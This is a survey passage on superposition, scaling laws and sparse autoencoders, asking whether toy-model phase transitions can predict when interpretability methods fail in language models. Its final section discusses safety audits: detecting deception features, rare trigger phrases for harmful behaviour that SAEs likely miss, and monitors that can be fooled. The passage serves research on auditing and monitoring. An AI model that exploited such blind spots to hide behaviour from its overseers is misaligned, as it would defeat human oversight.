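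For language, the two regimes predict very different things. Token frequencies have an ε close to 1, so weak superposition would give an exponent near 0 and strong superposition an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

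with the same C and a for every model and a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The result was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. That is far from 0, though it is also a little more than two standard errors below 1.

The vectors also appeared to be in strong superposition. No token in any model had a near-zero vector. After the vectors were scaled to equal length, their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

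So the output head appears to be fully represented, but this is weaker evidence about the rest of the model than it may seem.

The absence of a group of short vectors has another possible explanation. A token whose vector had zero length would always score 0, and the model could lower its probability only by raising the scores of other tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may lead the model to give even unimportant tokens their own vectors. This doesn't apply to the toy autoencoder, where a bias can set the output for a dropped feature. The overlaps are not very informative either, since independent random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

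The output head may also be the wrong place to look for a transition. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula Ē log(n/Ē) gives a critical width of about 11 if one token counts as active at a time, and about 345 if 50 plausible next tokens do. The narrowest of these models is 512 dimensions wide. The estimates are rough because the formula assumes squared error and many active features, but they suggest that every model in the comparison was already past the transition for tokens. The middle layers could have far more concepts than there are tokens, with hundreds active at once, and the output head reveals little about them.

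The exponent has a different weakness, because larger models are deeper as well as wider and have more parameters of every kind. Liu and colleagues checked the exponent on Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. In that family, the number of parameters N grows as m^2.52 and the reducible part of the loss falls as N^(−0.35), so it falls with width as m^(−0.88). Any explanation for the 0.35 would give the same exponent for width, whether or not it involved superposition.

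### Width, depth and shape

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, try to separate these contributions. They write the loss as

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate and ℓ is the number of layers. The width term comes from overlapping features. The depth term comes from the idea that layers do similar jobs and average out one another's errors.

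Liu and Gore fixed all three exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. For the Pythia family, they first estimated the loss each model would reach with unlimited training. They then fitted three unknowns (c_m, c_ℓ and L₀) to the six estimates for the largest models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time. They left out the two smallest models because limits of architecture did not yet dominate their loss, but these are also the two narrowest models, where a departure from the 1/m curve would be easiest to see.

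The Chinchilla data cover more widths and depths and fit the formula well. A third family, Farseer, cannot be used to separate the two terms, because width is exactly proportional to depth in its models and so the terms always shrink together.

If the formula is right, width matters more than depth. The number of parameters grows roughly as m²ℓ, so at a fixed size, a 1% increase in width requires about a 2% decrease in depth. At the best shape, the benefit of more width equals the harm from less depth, so the width term is twice as large as the depth term. The best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla is about 64. But any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, so the coefficients are hard to infer from the shapes developers choose.

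The fits show that the data are compatible with a smooth c_m/m term, but Liu and Gore did not compare it with a term that changes form at a critical width.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, varied shape more systematically, but in much smaller models. They trained 152 configurations at twelve fixed sizes between 0.3 and 50 million parameters, trading depth against width at each size. The best depth grew as N^0.46, faster than the N^(1/3) that follows from Liu and Gore's formula. This shows that the balance between width and depth can shift with scale, but it doesn't refute the formula, which is meant for large models.

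Sun and colleagues also used a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to its inputs and how much those responses overlap. At 10 million parameters and above, shapes with a lower loss almost always had a lower value of this measure, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the two were not positively correlated. The measure does not count features, so this difference does not establish a transition in how models represent them. In a toy autoencoder, the measure fell along with the loss even where the network did slightly worse than outputting the average training example.

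### Narrow students of a wider model

To isolate width, Sarkar and Deka held depth fixed. They used distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The five students also had 24 layers, with widths from 128 to 1,024.

Their prediction starts from an SAE with 32,768 learned directions, trained on 300 million tokens. In layer 12, 28,665 of the directions were active on more than one token in 100,000, and they take this count as the number of features, n. The average number active at once, Ē, was 218. The formula Ē log(n/Ē) then gives the critical width of 1,065 mentioned earlier. They assume that a narrower student stores features in proportion to its width and keeps the most important ones, with importance measured by each direction's mean squared coefficient.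 The summed importance of the dropped features gives the predicted loss.

These predictions are in different units from the measured loss, the divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Sarkar and Deka therefore multiplied them by a fitted constant and added another. They also fitted a plain power law in width, 11.6 × m^(−0.47) + 0.13, which makes no reference to features. The last two columns below follow from the published fits:

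| Student width | Features dropped, as predicted | Measured loss | Feature-based fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The feature-based fit has an R² of 0.993, but it fits two free constants to only five points. The power law, with three constants, reaches 0.998. The two fits differ most between widths 768 and 1,024, where the feature-based fit predicts an improvement of only 0.01 because the features a student gains there are so unimportant. The measured improvement was 0.07, close to the power law's prediction.

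Sarkar and Deka argue that each student's loss settles at a floor that no amount of training could get it below. This is doubtful because the widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.59 must therefore come from training, which covered only about 490 million tokens. Sarkar and Deka subtract 0.59 from every student's loss as a baseline, assuming that this amount does not depend on width. But the narrowest student's loss was also still falling slowly, by another 2.8% when they extended training from 30,000 to 40,000 steps.

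The estimated critical width is also sensitive to the sparsity penalty that the experimenter chooses for the SAE, because it depends mainly on the number of directions active at once, which the penalty affects. With 32 active directions, a common setting, the same formula gives a critical width of about 220. For layer 8, the paper's table of measurements reports an average of 235 active directions, which gives a critical width of 1,147. Its description of training reports an average of about 7,400, which would give a critical width of more than 10,000.

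No student was wider than 1,065, so the experiment could not have shown a change at that width even if the estimate were exact. Sarkar and Deka also did not check whether individual features vanish as students get narrower, which they name as a next step. They trained linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sports. All six could still be detected in the narrowest student, with an average change in accuracy of 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that the extra loss comes from thousands of finer features. That may be true, but these probes would give much the same result if the narrow student had stored every feature a little less accurately.

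### What larger SAEs find

SAEs show the middle layers more directly. If a model had a fixed set of features that an SAE could fully capture, enlarging the SAE's dictionary (its set of learned directions) should eventually stop helping.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic whose size the company has not published. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. Many of the directions in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

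| Learned directions | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, while the number of directions in use grew about 11-fold. This gap may not be the beginning of a limit, because Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead (unused) directions. The SAE's training loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation, with no sign of a break. They also found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to include a direction for it.

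More recent measurements by Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, show the same gradual improvement in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With 32 directions active on average, SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 learned directions explained 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% of the variance in layer 15. Each doubling helped somewhat less than the one before. The fitted curve is

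explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328/D^0.486 − (a term for limited training data)

where D is the number of directions in thousands. The dictionary term falls from about 8.5 percentage points at the smallest size to 3 at the largest.

The constant 0.760 is an extrapolation from single training runs at one level of sparsity, with 32 directions active at a time. If the extrapolation holds, 24% of the variance would remain unexplained at that sparsity, however large the dictionary and however much data it trained on. Another SAE in the same study, a JumpReLU design with 32,000 directions and about 100 active at a time, explained 76.3%, which is already above that limit. The remaining error therefore depends heavily on how many directions the SAE may use at once, and it is not a measure of how much of the model's activity no SAE could explain.

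Reconstruction was also a poor guide to feature absorption. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of distinct activation vectors in the training data while keeping the length of training fixed. In the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 directions, using more distinct vectors improved reconstruction but made absorption worse.

### Why the number of directions is not the number of features

Some features may not be single directions, which makes them hard to count this way. Suppose a quantity such as the day of the week varies around a circle in activation space, and the SAE can use only one active direction at a time to represent it. The average squared error is about 3% of the vector's squared length with 10 evenly spaced directions, 0.8% with 20, and 0.2% with 40. Adding directions keeps reducing the error for the circle, whereas an ordinary feature needs only one.

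This also affects which features the SAE misses. Going from 20 to 40 directions on the circle lowers the error by about 0.03% of the squared length per added direction. Learning an ordinary feature of equal strength that fires 3,000 times less often than the circle would lower the error by about the same amount, so adding these directions would lower the error more than learning any rarer feature of that strength. Without knowing how common such curved representations are in language models, we can't say what share of a large dictionary they take up.

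The directions an SAE learns also depend on its random initial weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. If the dictionary were a list of the model's features, two runs should mostly agree. The disagreement could mean that each run finds a different part of a much longer list, or that many of the directions are arbitrary.

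### Near-random directions score almost as well

Real models, unlike synthetic data, have no known true directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues built a baseline that should do badly if the usual scores reflect feature recovery. They started each SAE direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 directions and 500 million tokens of text.

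| Score | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model describes a direction based on the texts that activate it most, then uses that description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the direction. Random guessing scores 0.5. Probing tests whether a single coefficient predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review, again with 0.5 for chance. Editing tests whether swapping coefficients can change one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

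The SAEs constrained to stay "near random" may still have learned a good deal of real structure. The cosine limit of 0.8 let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so one that started at right angles to a feature could reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but probing results barely changed, probably because some of the tens of thousands of coefficients will match almost any property by chance.

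Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. It is a serious problem for anyone looking for a transition, because the scores might hardly change even if recovery in a language model fell from nearly complete to nearly absent at some scale. Most of the constrained directions could not meet the synthetic tests' standard for recovery, a cosine above 0.8, yet the interpretability score differed by only 0.03 between the two kinds of SAE.

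### Smooth curves and sharp cut-offs

None of these measurements shows a jump or a bend with scale, though several could not have shown one. The largest models with a published size in these studies have about 70 billion parameters, and they appear only in the analysis of the output head. Measuring larger models may not help much, since Liu and colleagues note that growth from 70 to 700 billion parameters seems to have been mainly in depth.

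A study could also report a threshold where none exists. Koriagin and colleagues asked how many different activation vectors an SAE needs before further ones stop helping. They defined this as the smallest tested number that brings explained variance within a chosen distance of the best result:

| Training data | Within 0.010 | Within 0.005 | Within 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
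| Mathematical text | 40 million | 80 million | 80 million |

For Python code, each halving of the tolerance doubles the "saturation point". The underlying curve has no special point there, and explained variance rises smoothly from 70.8% to 71.2% and 71.4% at these three sizes, then reaches 71.6% at 640 million. Koriagin and colleagues report this sensitivity and recommend using the numbers only as a guide to storage.

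Scores that give credit only for fully correct answers can make gradual improvement look like a jump, even when accuracy on individual tokens rises steadily. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per token, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 98% per token, 82% of the time.

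Feature recovery has the same weakness, because researchers usually count a feature as recovered once its cosine similarity passes a cut-off. In a hypothetical series of five SAEs, the average cosine similarity rises from 0.70 to 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across features. With a cut-off of 0.8, the share of features recovered goes from 0% to 1%, 50%, 99% and 100%. With a cut-off of 0.9, the share stays at or below 1% until the last SAE, where it reaches 50%. A real transition would stay in the same place when the cut-off changed.

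Averages can also hide steps that do exist. An SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. A feature with firing probability p is absent from U independent activation vectors with probability (1 − p)^U, so its chance of appearing at least once rises from 5% to 95% as U grows about 60-fold. Features in language differ in frequency by much more than that. Each would first appear within its own fairly narrow range of U, but the total number that had appeared would rise smoothly over many orders of magnitude. The link that Templeton and colleagues found between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size it needs is consistent with this. Testing whether the individual steps are sharp would require tracking a large set of concepts with known and similar frequencies, such as place names, through dictionaries that grow in small increments.

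## Can toy-model transitions predict interpretability failure?

Nobody has yet observed in a language model any of the transitions seen in toy models. But if toy models capture what matters about larger networks, researchers might be able to predict such a transition, along with the accompanying failure of methods like SAEs.

The toy autoencoder needs only sparse features, a layer too narrow to hold them separately, and a nonlinearity to produce a transition. Language models have all of these, and Guo and colleagues expect similar transitions in other networks because the ingredients are so common. In the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing a research organisation, a co-author of the paper by Chen and colleagues similarly conjectured that since putting features into superposition is a phase transition in toy models, it is probably one in larger models too.

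In this view, transitions vary in size. The formation of induction heads changes how the whole network computes, so researchers found it early. A single feature entering superposition changes very little, so detecting it would take finer tools. That would explain why nobody has seen such a transition in a language model, but it also makes the conjecture hard to test. According to the same discussion, Bayesian phase transitions in larger networks were "not established yet", though the participants working on them expected to find them.

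The conjecture is about training and the posterior. Predicting when an SAE will fail takes a longer argument, with five premises:

1. A layer's activations are sparse sums of roughly independent features, each with its own direction.
2. Competition for limited width determines how real networks arrange their features.
3. Crossing a transition changes what an interpreter can recover.
4. Researchers can calculate where the transition lies before a method fails.
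5. The failure is sharp, and the usual scores reveal it.

If all five held, a developer could work out before training whether people would be able to inspect the finished model. That would be valuable because the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

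### Features that are neither separate nor independent

The toy-model theory assumes that features are directions, and word arithmetic, linear probes and SAEs all suggest that many are. It also assumes that features are mostly independent, which is clearly false for text.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the toy autoencoder's synthetic features with the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, leaving out function words. Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. The experimenter still knows the true features, but now "December" tends to occur with "January" and "Christmas".

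With features like these, interference can help. Suppose two words always occur together, and the network stores both in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. When they occur, the reading for each word is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and half of it comes from the other word. McGrath's "confused" solution for independent features has the same weights, but there the overlap introduces errors into the readings. More generally, if the feature values vary in only m independent ways, a linear network of width m can reconstruct all of them exactly. Feature i then gets a fraction 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² of its reading from other features.

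Real text fits this description only approximately, and the trained network used both helpful interference and the usual filtering by the ReLU. The network reconstructed almost nothing of the word "Beatles" or a band member's surname when that word was the only input, but in real passages its reconstruction explained more than half of the variance of these words. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

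Correlated features can also cause errors in the test Guo and colleagues use to tell partial from full representation. A linear projection onto 1,000 dimensions gives 10,000 features a total squared length of 1,000, so a typical direction has a length of about 0.3. If all the lengths were equal, the participation ratio r would equal n, and the test would indicate full representation no matter how far the layer was below the critical width. Weight decay favors such solutions because the usual arrangement requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature it represents. Prieto and colleagues found more of this structure in networks trained with weight decay, which is common in language model training.

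The arrangement of features still depended on width in their experiments. Twelve features with circular correlations formed a circle in ReLU networks of width less than 6 and opposed pairs at widths of 6 to 10. At width 12, each had its own dimension. In the Wikipedia networks, the months of the year also formed a circle, which disappeared at a smaller width than the ordered arrangement of Roman numerals did. A layer can therefore be past a transition for one group of features but not for another, so no single critical width describes it.

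Some circles and maps have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative direction of pairs of cities from among the 1,000 largest in the US. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe could locate cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The features could reasonably be counted as 1,000 cities, each rarely active, or as the two coordinates the network mostly relied on, which vary with every input. The choice changes both n and Ē, and therefore any threshold calculated from them.

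Even if features were independent, an SAE could still learn mixed directions. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), SAEs learn them because features often fire together, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that each fire on 30% of inputs fire together on 9% of inputs, while two perfectly correlated features that each fire on 0.1% of inputs fire together on only 0.1%.

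None of this rules out transitions in language models. Guo and colleagues still found a transition when features were moderately unequal and correlated, though at a different width. The Wikipedia experiment is also a toy model, and Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full theory of when helpful interference takes over from filtering. The assumption of independent directions therefore seems good enough to suggest that transitions exist, but too crude to predict where they occur.

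### Polysemantic neurons with width to spare

The best sign that width constrains real networks is that the loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width. But features can also end up sharing neurons when a network has plenty of neurons to represent them separately.

In *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder with more neurons than features, presenting one feature at a time and penalising the sum of the absolute activations. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with equal strength, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes its larger weights up more strongly. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that, by chance, started with the largest weight for that feature.

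By chance, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features can stay. That happens in half of the cases, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

n(n − 1)/(4m)

The experiments followed this trend. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about 25 polysemantic neurons at a width of 10,000 neurons and about 12 at 20,000. The number falls smoothly, with no critical width. It becomes negligible only once the number of neurons is comparable to the square of the number of features, or a trillion neurons for a million features.

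The obvious weakness is that these features never fire together, so an opposed pair can share a neuron without increasing the loss. If they sometimes did, they would partly cancel, and giving them separate neurons would lower the loss. Lecomte and colleagues reply that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but they have not measured how much coincidence would undo the effect. Language models also aren't usually trained with a penalty on activations, but the team's later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, shows that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

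We don't know how much of the polysemanticity in language models arises this way. The interpreter faces the same problem either way, since Bal's SAEs missed one member of some opposed pairs. A forecast based only on competition for width would miss this failure in a layer with room for every feature, and would also leave out the extra width a network needs to compute with its features.

### Storage can change without changing recovery

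An interpretability method fails when it misses a feature that the network has stored. If a layer has dropped a feature, no decoder can find it there, but later layers cannot read it from that layer either, so missing it is not a failure of interpretability.

Storage and recovery are only weakly linked for the features a network stores. In the simple theory of the critical width, when a network drops more features, the rest stay about as easy to read. Recovery can also change greatly while storage stays the same, as it did when Korznikov and colleagues switched types of SAE.

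Storage transitions do matter when researchers study a small model as a stand-in for a larger one. If the larger model represents features that the small one dropped, researchers who rely on a complete list of the small model's features will miss them, even though the SAE has not failed.

Eliminating superposition altogether would be a bigger change. Elhage and colleagues saw the sharp transitions in their toy models as a reason for hope, because a phase boundary implies a region with no superposition. If superposition only faded gradually, it could not be removed completely. In the toy autoencoder, penalizing the hidden activations is enough to reach that region, though this raises the loss. An interpreter could then find one feature direction, remove it, and look for the next. When directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the others.

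This is the clearest case of a transition that would make features easier to recover. However, it could greatly reduce a language model's performance. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people whose names probably account for less than one in a million tokens, and superposition is most useful for features that rare. Another complication is that neurons can remain polysemantic even when nothing forces features to share dimensions, as Lecomte and colleagues found.

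### Calculating the threshold in advance

A formula's forecast can be accurate when the experimenter knows all the inputs. For example, the absorption boundary in *HiPACE* was accurate for most of the trained SAEs, and all of the misses came from families with 16 child features.

In a language model, nobody knows n or Ē, so researchers estimate them with an SAE, the tool whose failure they want to predict. Plascencia's data, where the true values are known, show how wrong these estimates can be. The true values give a critical width of about 28, well below the layer's width of 64. In one setting, the trained SAEs had about 123 directions active on an average input, which gives a critical width of about 90 and puts the layer on the wrong side of the transition. The formula does not really apply when half the features are active, but a researcher who had only the SAE would not know that the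 123 was wrong.

Underestimating the critical width is more dangerous, and the estimate tends to fall as the SAE misses more features. Suppose a layer has a million features with 500 active at once, which gives a critical width of about 3,800. If an SAE finds only 100,000 of them, with 100 active at once, we would estimate a critical width of about 690. For a layer of width 2,048, we would then wrongly conclude that the network represents all its features, when it has dropped many of them.

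Guo and colleagues suggest working backwards, using the observed transition and the loss to estimate the statistics of the features. In their toy model, this would need only two measurements. Above the critical width, the loss summed over all features is about (2/3)Ē × m*/m. Measuring this loss and m* therefore gives Ē, and the formula for m* then gives

n = Ē × e^(m*/Ē)

The exponential makes the estimate of n extremely sensitive to errors. For a network with n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, a small error in the measured critical width has these effects:

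| Error in measured m* | Estimated Ē | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 56 | 4,100 |
| None | 50 | 10,000 |
| +10% | 45 | 28,000 |
| +20% | 42 | 86,000 |

The estimate of Ē is robust, which is useful because Ē matters more for the critical width. But the unknown constant in the formula for m* could easily cause an error of more than 20%. Another problem is that training loss measures how well a language model predicts text rather than how well one layer preserves its features. The method also works only after someone has observed the transition in a series of models, so it could help predict what happens in other models with similar statistics, but not where the transition will first appear.

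Researchers can also avoid the circularity by using features they already know. Prieto and colleagues showed that words in Wikipedia passages can serve as known features. Elhage and colleagues suggest building a language model without superposition, even one that performs poorly, and using its features as a reference for studying ordinary models. It is uncertain whether the two models would have the same features.

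Correct values of n and Ē would still leave the recovery threshold undetermined, because it also depends on the decoder.

### Gradual failures and insensitive scores

In the available tests, SAEs mostly got worse gradually. This gradual decline could be a helpful warning if the usual scores tracked it. But Korznikov and colleagues found that near-random SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that the scores don't track it.

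Training curves don't help much either. In Plascencia's runs, the reconstruction error collapsed within a few thousand updates, which by itself would have made the runs look successful. The sparsity penalty then fell very slowly, while the learned directions turned only part of the way towards the true ones.

Other factors can also affect scores meant to detect superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines words with several meanings, such as "bank". In SAEs trained on GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active directions in each layer did not distinguish between a word's meanings. The proportions were nearly the same in an SAE with 128,000 directions as in one with 32,000. One direction was automatically labeled as representing adjectives and adverbs that intensify sound or scale, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

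Standard scores can count a neuron's response to an ambiguous word as evidence that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts. For inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form, so these neurons may have been responding to the word itself. A score like this could stay high after superposition had disappeared, or change because the text contained more ambiguous words.

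### What toy models can establish

A toy model can prove that something is possible, explain how it happens, or predict when it will happen in a particular network.

A toy example is enough to show that something is possible, however little it resembles a language model. The toy autoencoder shows that trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions and can switch abruptly between arrangements. Experiments on synthetic data show that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly while missing nearly all the features, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery.

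The toy autoencoder's trade-off between dropping a feature and tolerating interference fits only some of the evidence from other settings. It is consistent with how language-model loss falls as width increases, but it does not account for interference that helps the model, or for neurons that become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each feature its own.

Elhage and colleagues judged their toy models mainly by whether they matched observations of neurons in real networks. Some neurons in their toy networks responded strongly to one feature and weakly to a few others. Many neurons in language models similarly seem to have a clear meaning at their highest activations but respond to unrelated things at lower ones. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would probably generalise, but they were much less sure about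 the geometric shapes and the jumps during training. They did not put sharp transitions between phases in either group.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of toy-model transitions because it requires the right formula, including its constant, and measured values for all its inputs. Nobody has yet predicted the size at which an interpretability method would fail on a language model and then confirmed the prediction. Sarkar and Deka came closest, but they predicted the loss of student networks rather than the failure of an SAE.

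The evidence strongly supports using toy models to prove what can happen, and partly supports the explanation drawn from them of why it happens. It does not yet support using them to make numerical forecasts for language models.

### Matching the tool's resolution to the model's

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing a different idea from physics, renormalisation, which is a family of methods for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales. Each step averages over the finest details and adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale measurements. Quantities that grow over repeated steps are called relevant, and physicists can ignore those that shrink.

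Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two limits on resolution. The implicit cutoff is the finest structure that a network has learned from its data. The explicit cutoff is the finest structure that an interpretability tool is set to resolve, which for an SAE depends on settings such as the number of directions. A small SAE might have one direction for scientists, while a larger one has separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Ideally, the tool should not be set to resolve finer structure than the network has learned, though researchers can choose a coarser description.

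If a network tends to store its most frequent features, its implicit cutoff is the rarest feature it represents. The SAE's explicit cutoff is the rarest feature it recovers, and the interpreter misses everything in between. In the unequal-frequency tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the best SAE missed more than half of the features. A critical width gives information about the network's cutoff, but an auditor also needs to know the SAE's.

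Greenspan and colleagues treat width, like dataset size and SAE size, as a control parameter that selects a broad regime, not as a scale itself. Knowing a network's width relative to m* would therefore not let us rank its features by their importance to a computation.

So far, they offer a research agenda. They do not claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory, and they have yet to find a natural scale for language models, which they expect to combine several measures. They eventually aim to bound how much the discarded details could affect a model's behaviour, or at least to find a diagnostic for when it is safe to ignore them. Such a bound would be valuable even without a complete list of features.

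### Safety claims that depend on a complete list

Much of Elhage and colleagues' interest in superposition came from AI safety. Someone who could list every feature of a model could make claims about all of them at once, and so perhaps rule out dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They suggest that it might be better to show that no "deception" feature takes part in certain computations than to show that the model has no such feature, because a model that understands the world should be able to represent deception. Either claim requires finding every relevant feature.

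Current methods fall far short of that standard. A list that contained 99% of a million features would still leave out 10,000, and rare features would probably be overrepresented among them because SAEs tend to miss those. A feature that fires on one token in ten billion has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 million tokens of SAE training data. A phrase that triggers harmful behaviour could easily be that rare.

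The evidence does not support numerical forecasts from a phase diagram, so we cannot use one to fill the gap by arguing that a network of a given width would have dropped such a rare feature anyway. That argument is also doubtful because a network in the toy models can keep a rare feature if the feature is important enough to the training loss.

An analysis can look complete on one kind of text and still fail on another. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks often place features at right angles to each other when those features occur together, so there may be little interference within a narrow topic. They warn that safety claims have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. According to *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, a post by the company Martian, most findings in the field have not been shown to hold beyond the narrow data on which researchers tested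 them.

Recent reviews are similarly cautious. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they list false confidence as a risk of interpretability itself. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in a layer to an explanation of what the network computes with it. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale.

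Claims about features that researchers have already found are more reliable, because they can test a monitor for a known concept on labelled examples, whatever else the layer contains. An SAE may not be the best tool for this, since the post by Martian cites a Google DeepMind result in which SAEs did worse than a linear probe on a safety-relevant classification task.

One way to assess claims that a feature is absent is to measure how often auditors miss features known to be present. Developers could train features into a model and ask a separate team to find them. If the team found all 30 of 30, the developers could be 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of similar features. In a model with a million such features, the team could still miss up to 100,000, and the test would not show how well it finds other kinds of features.
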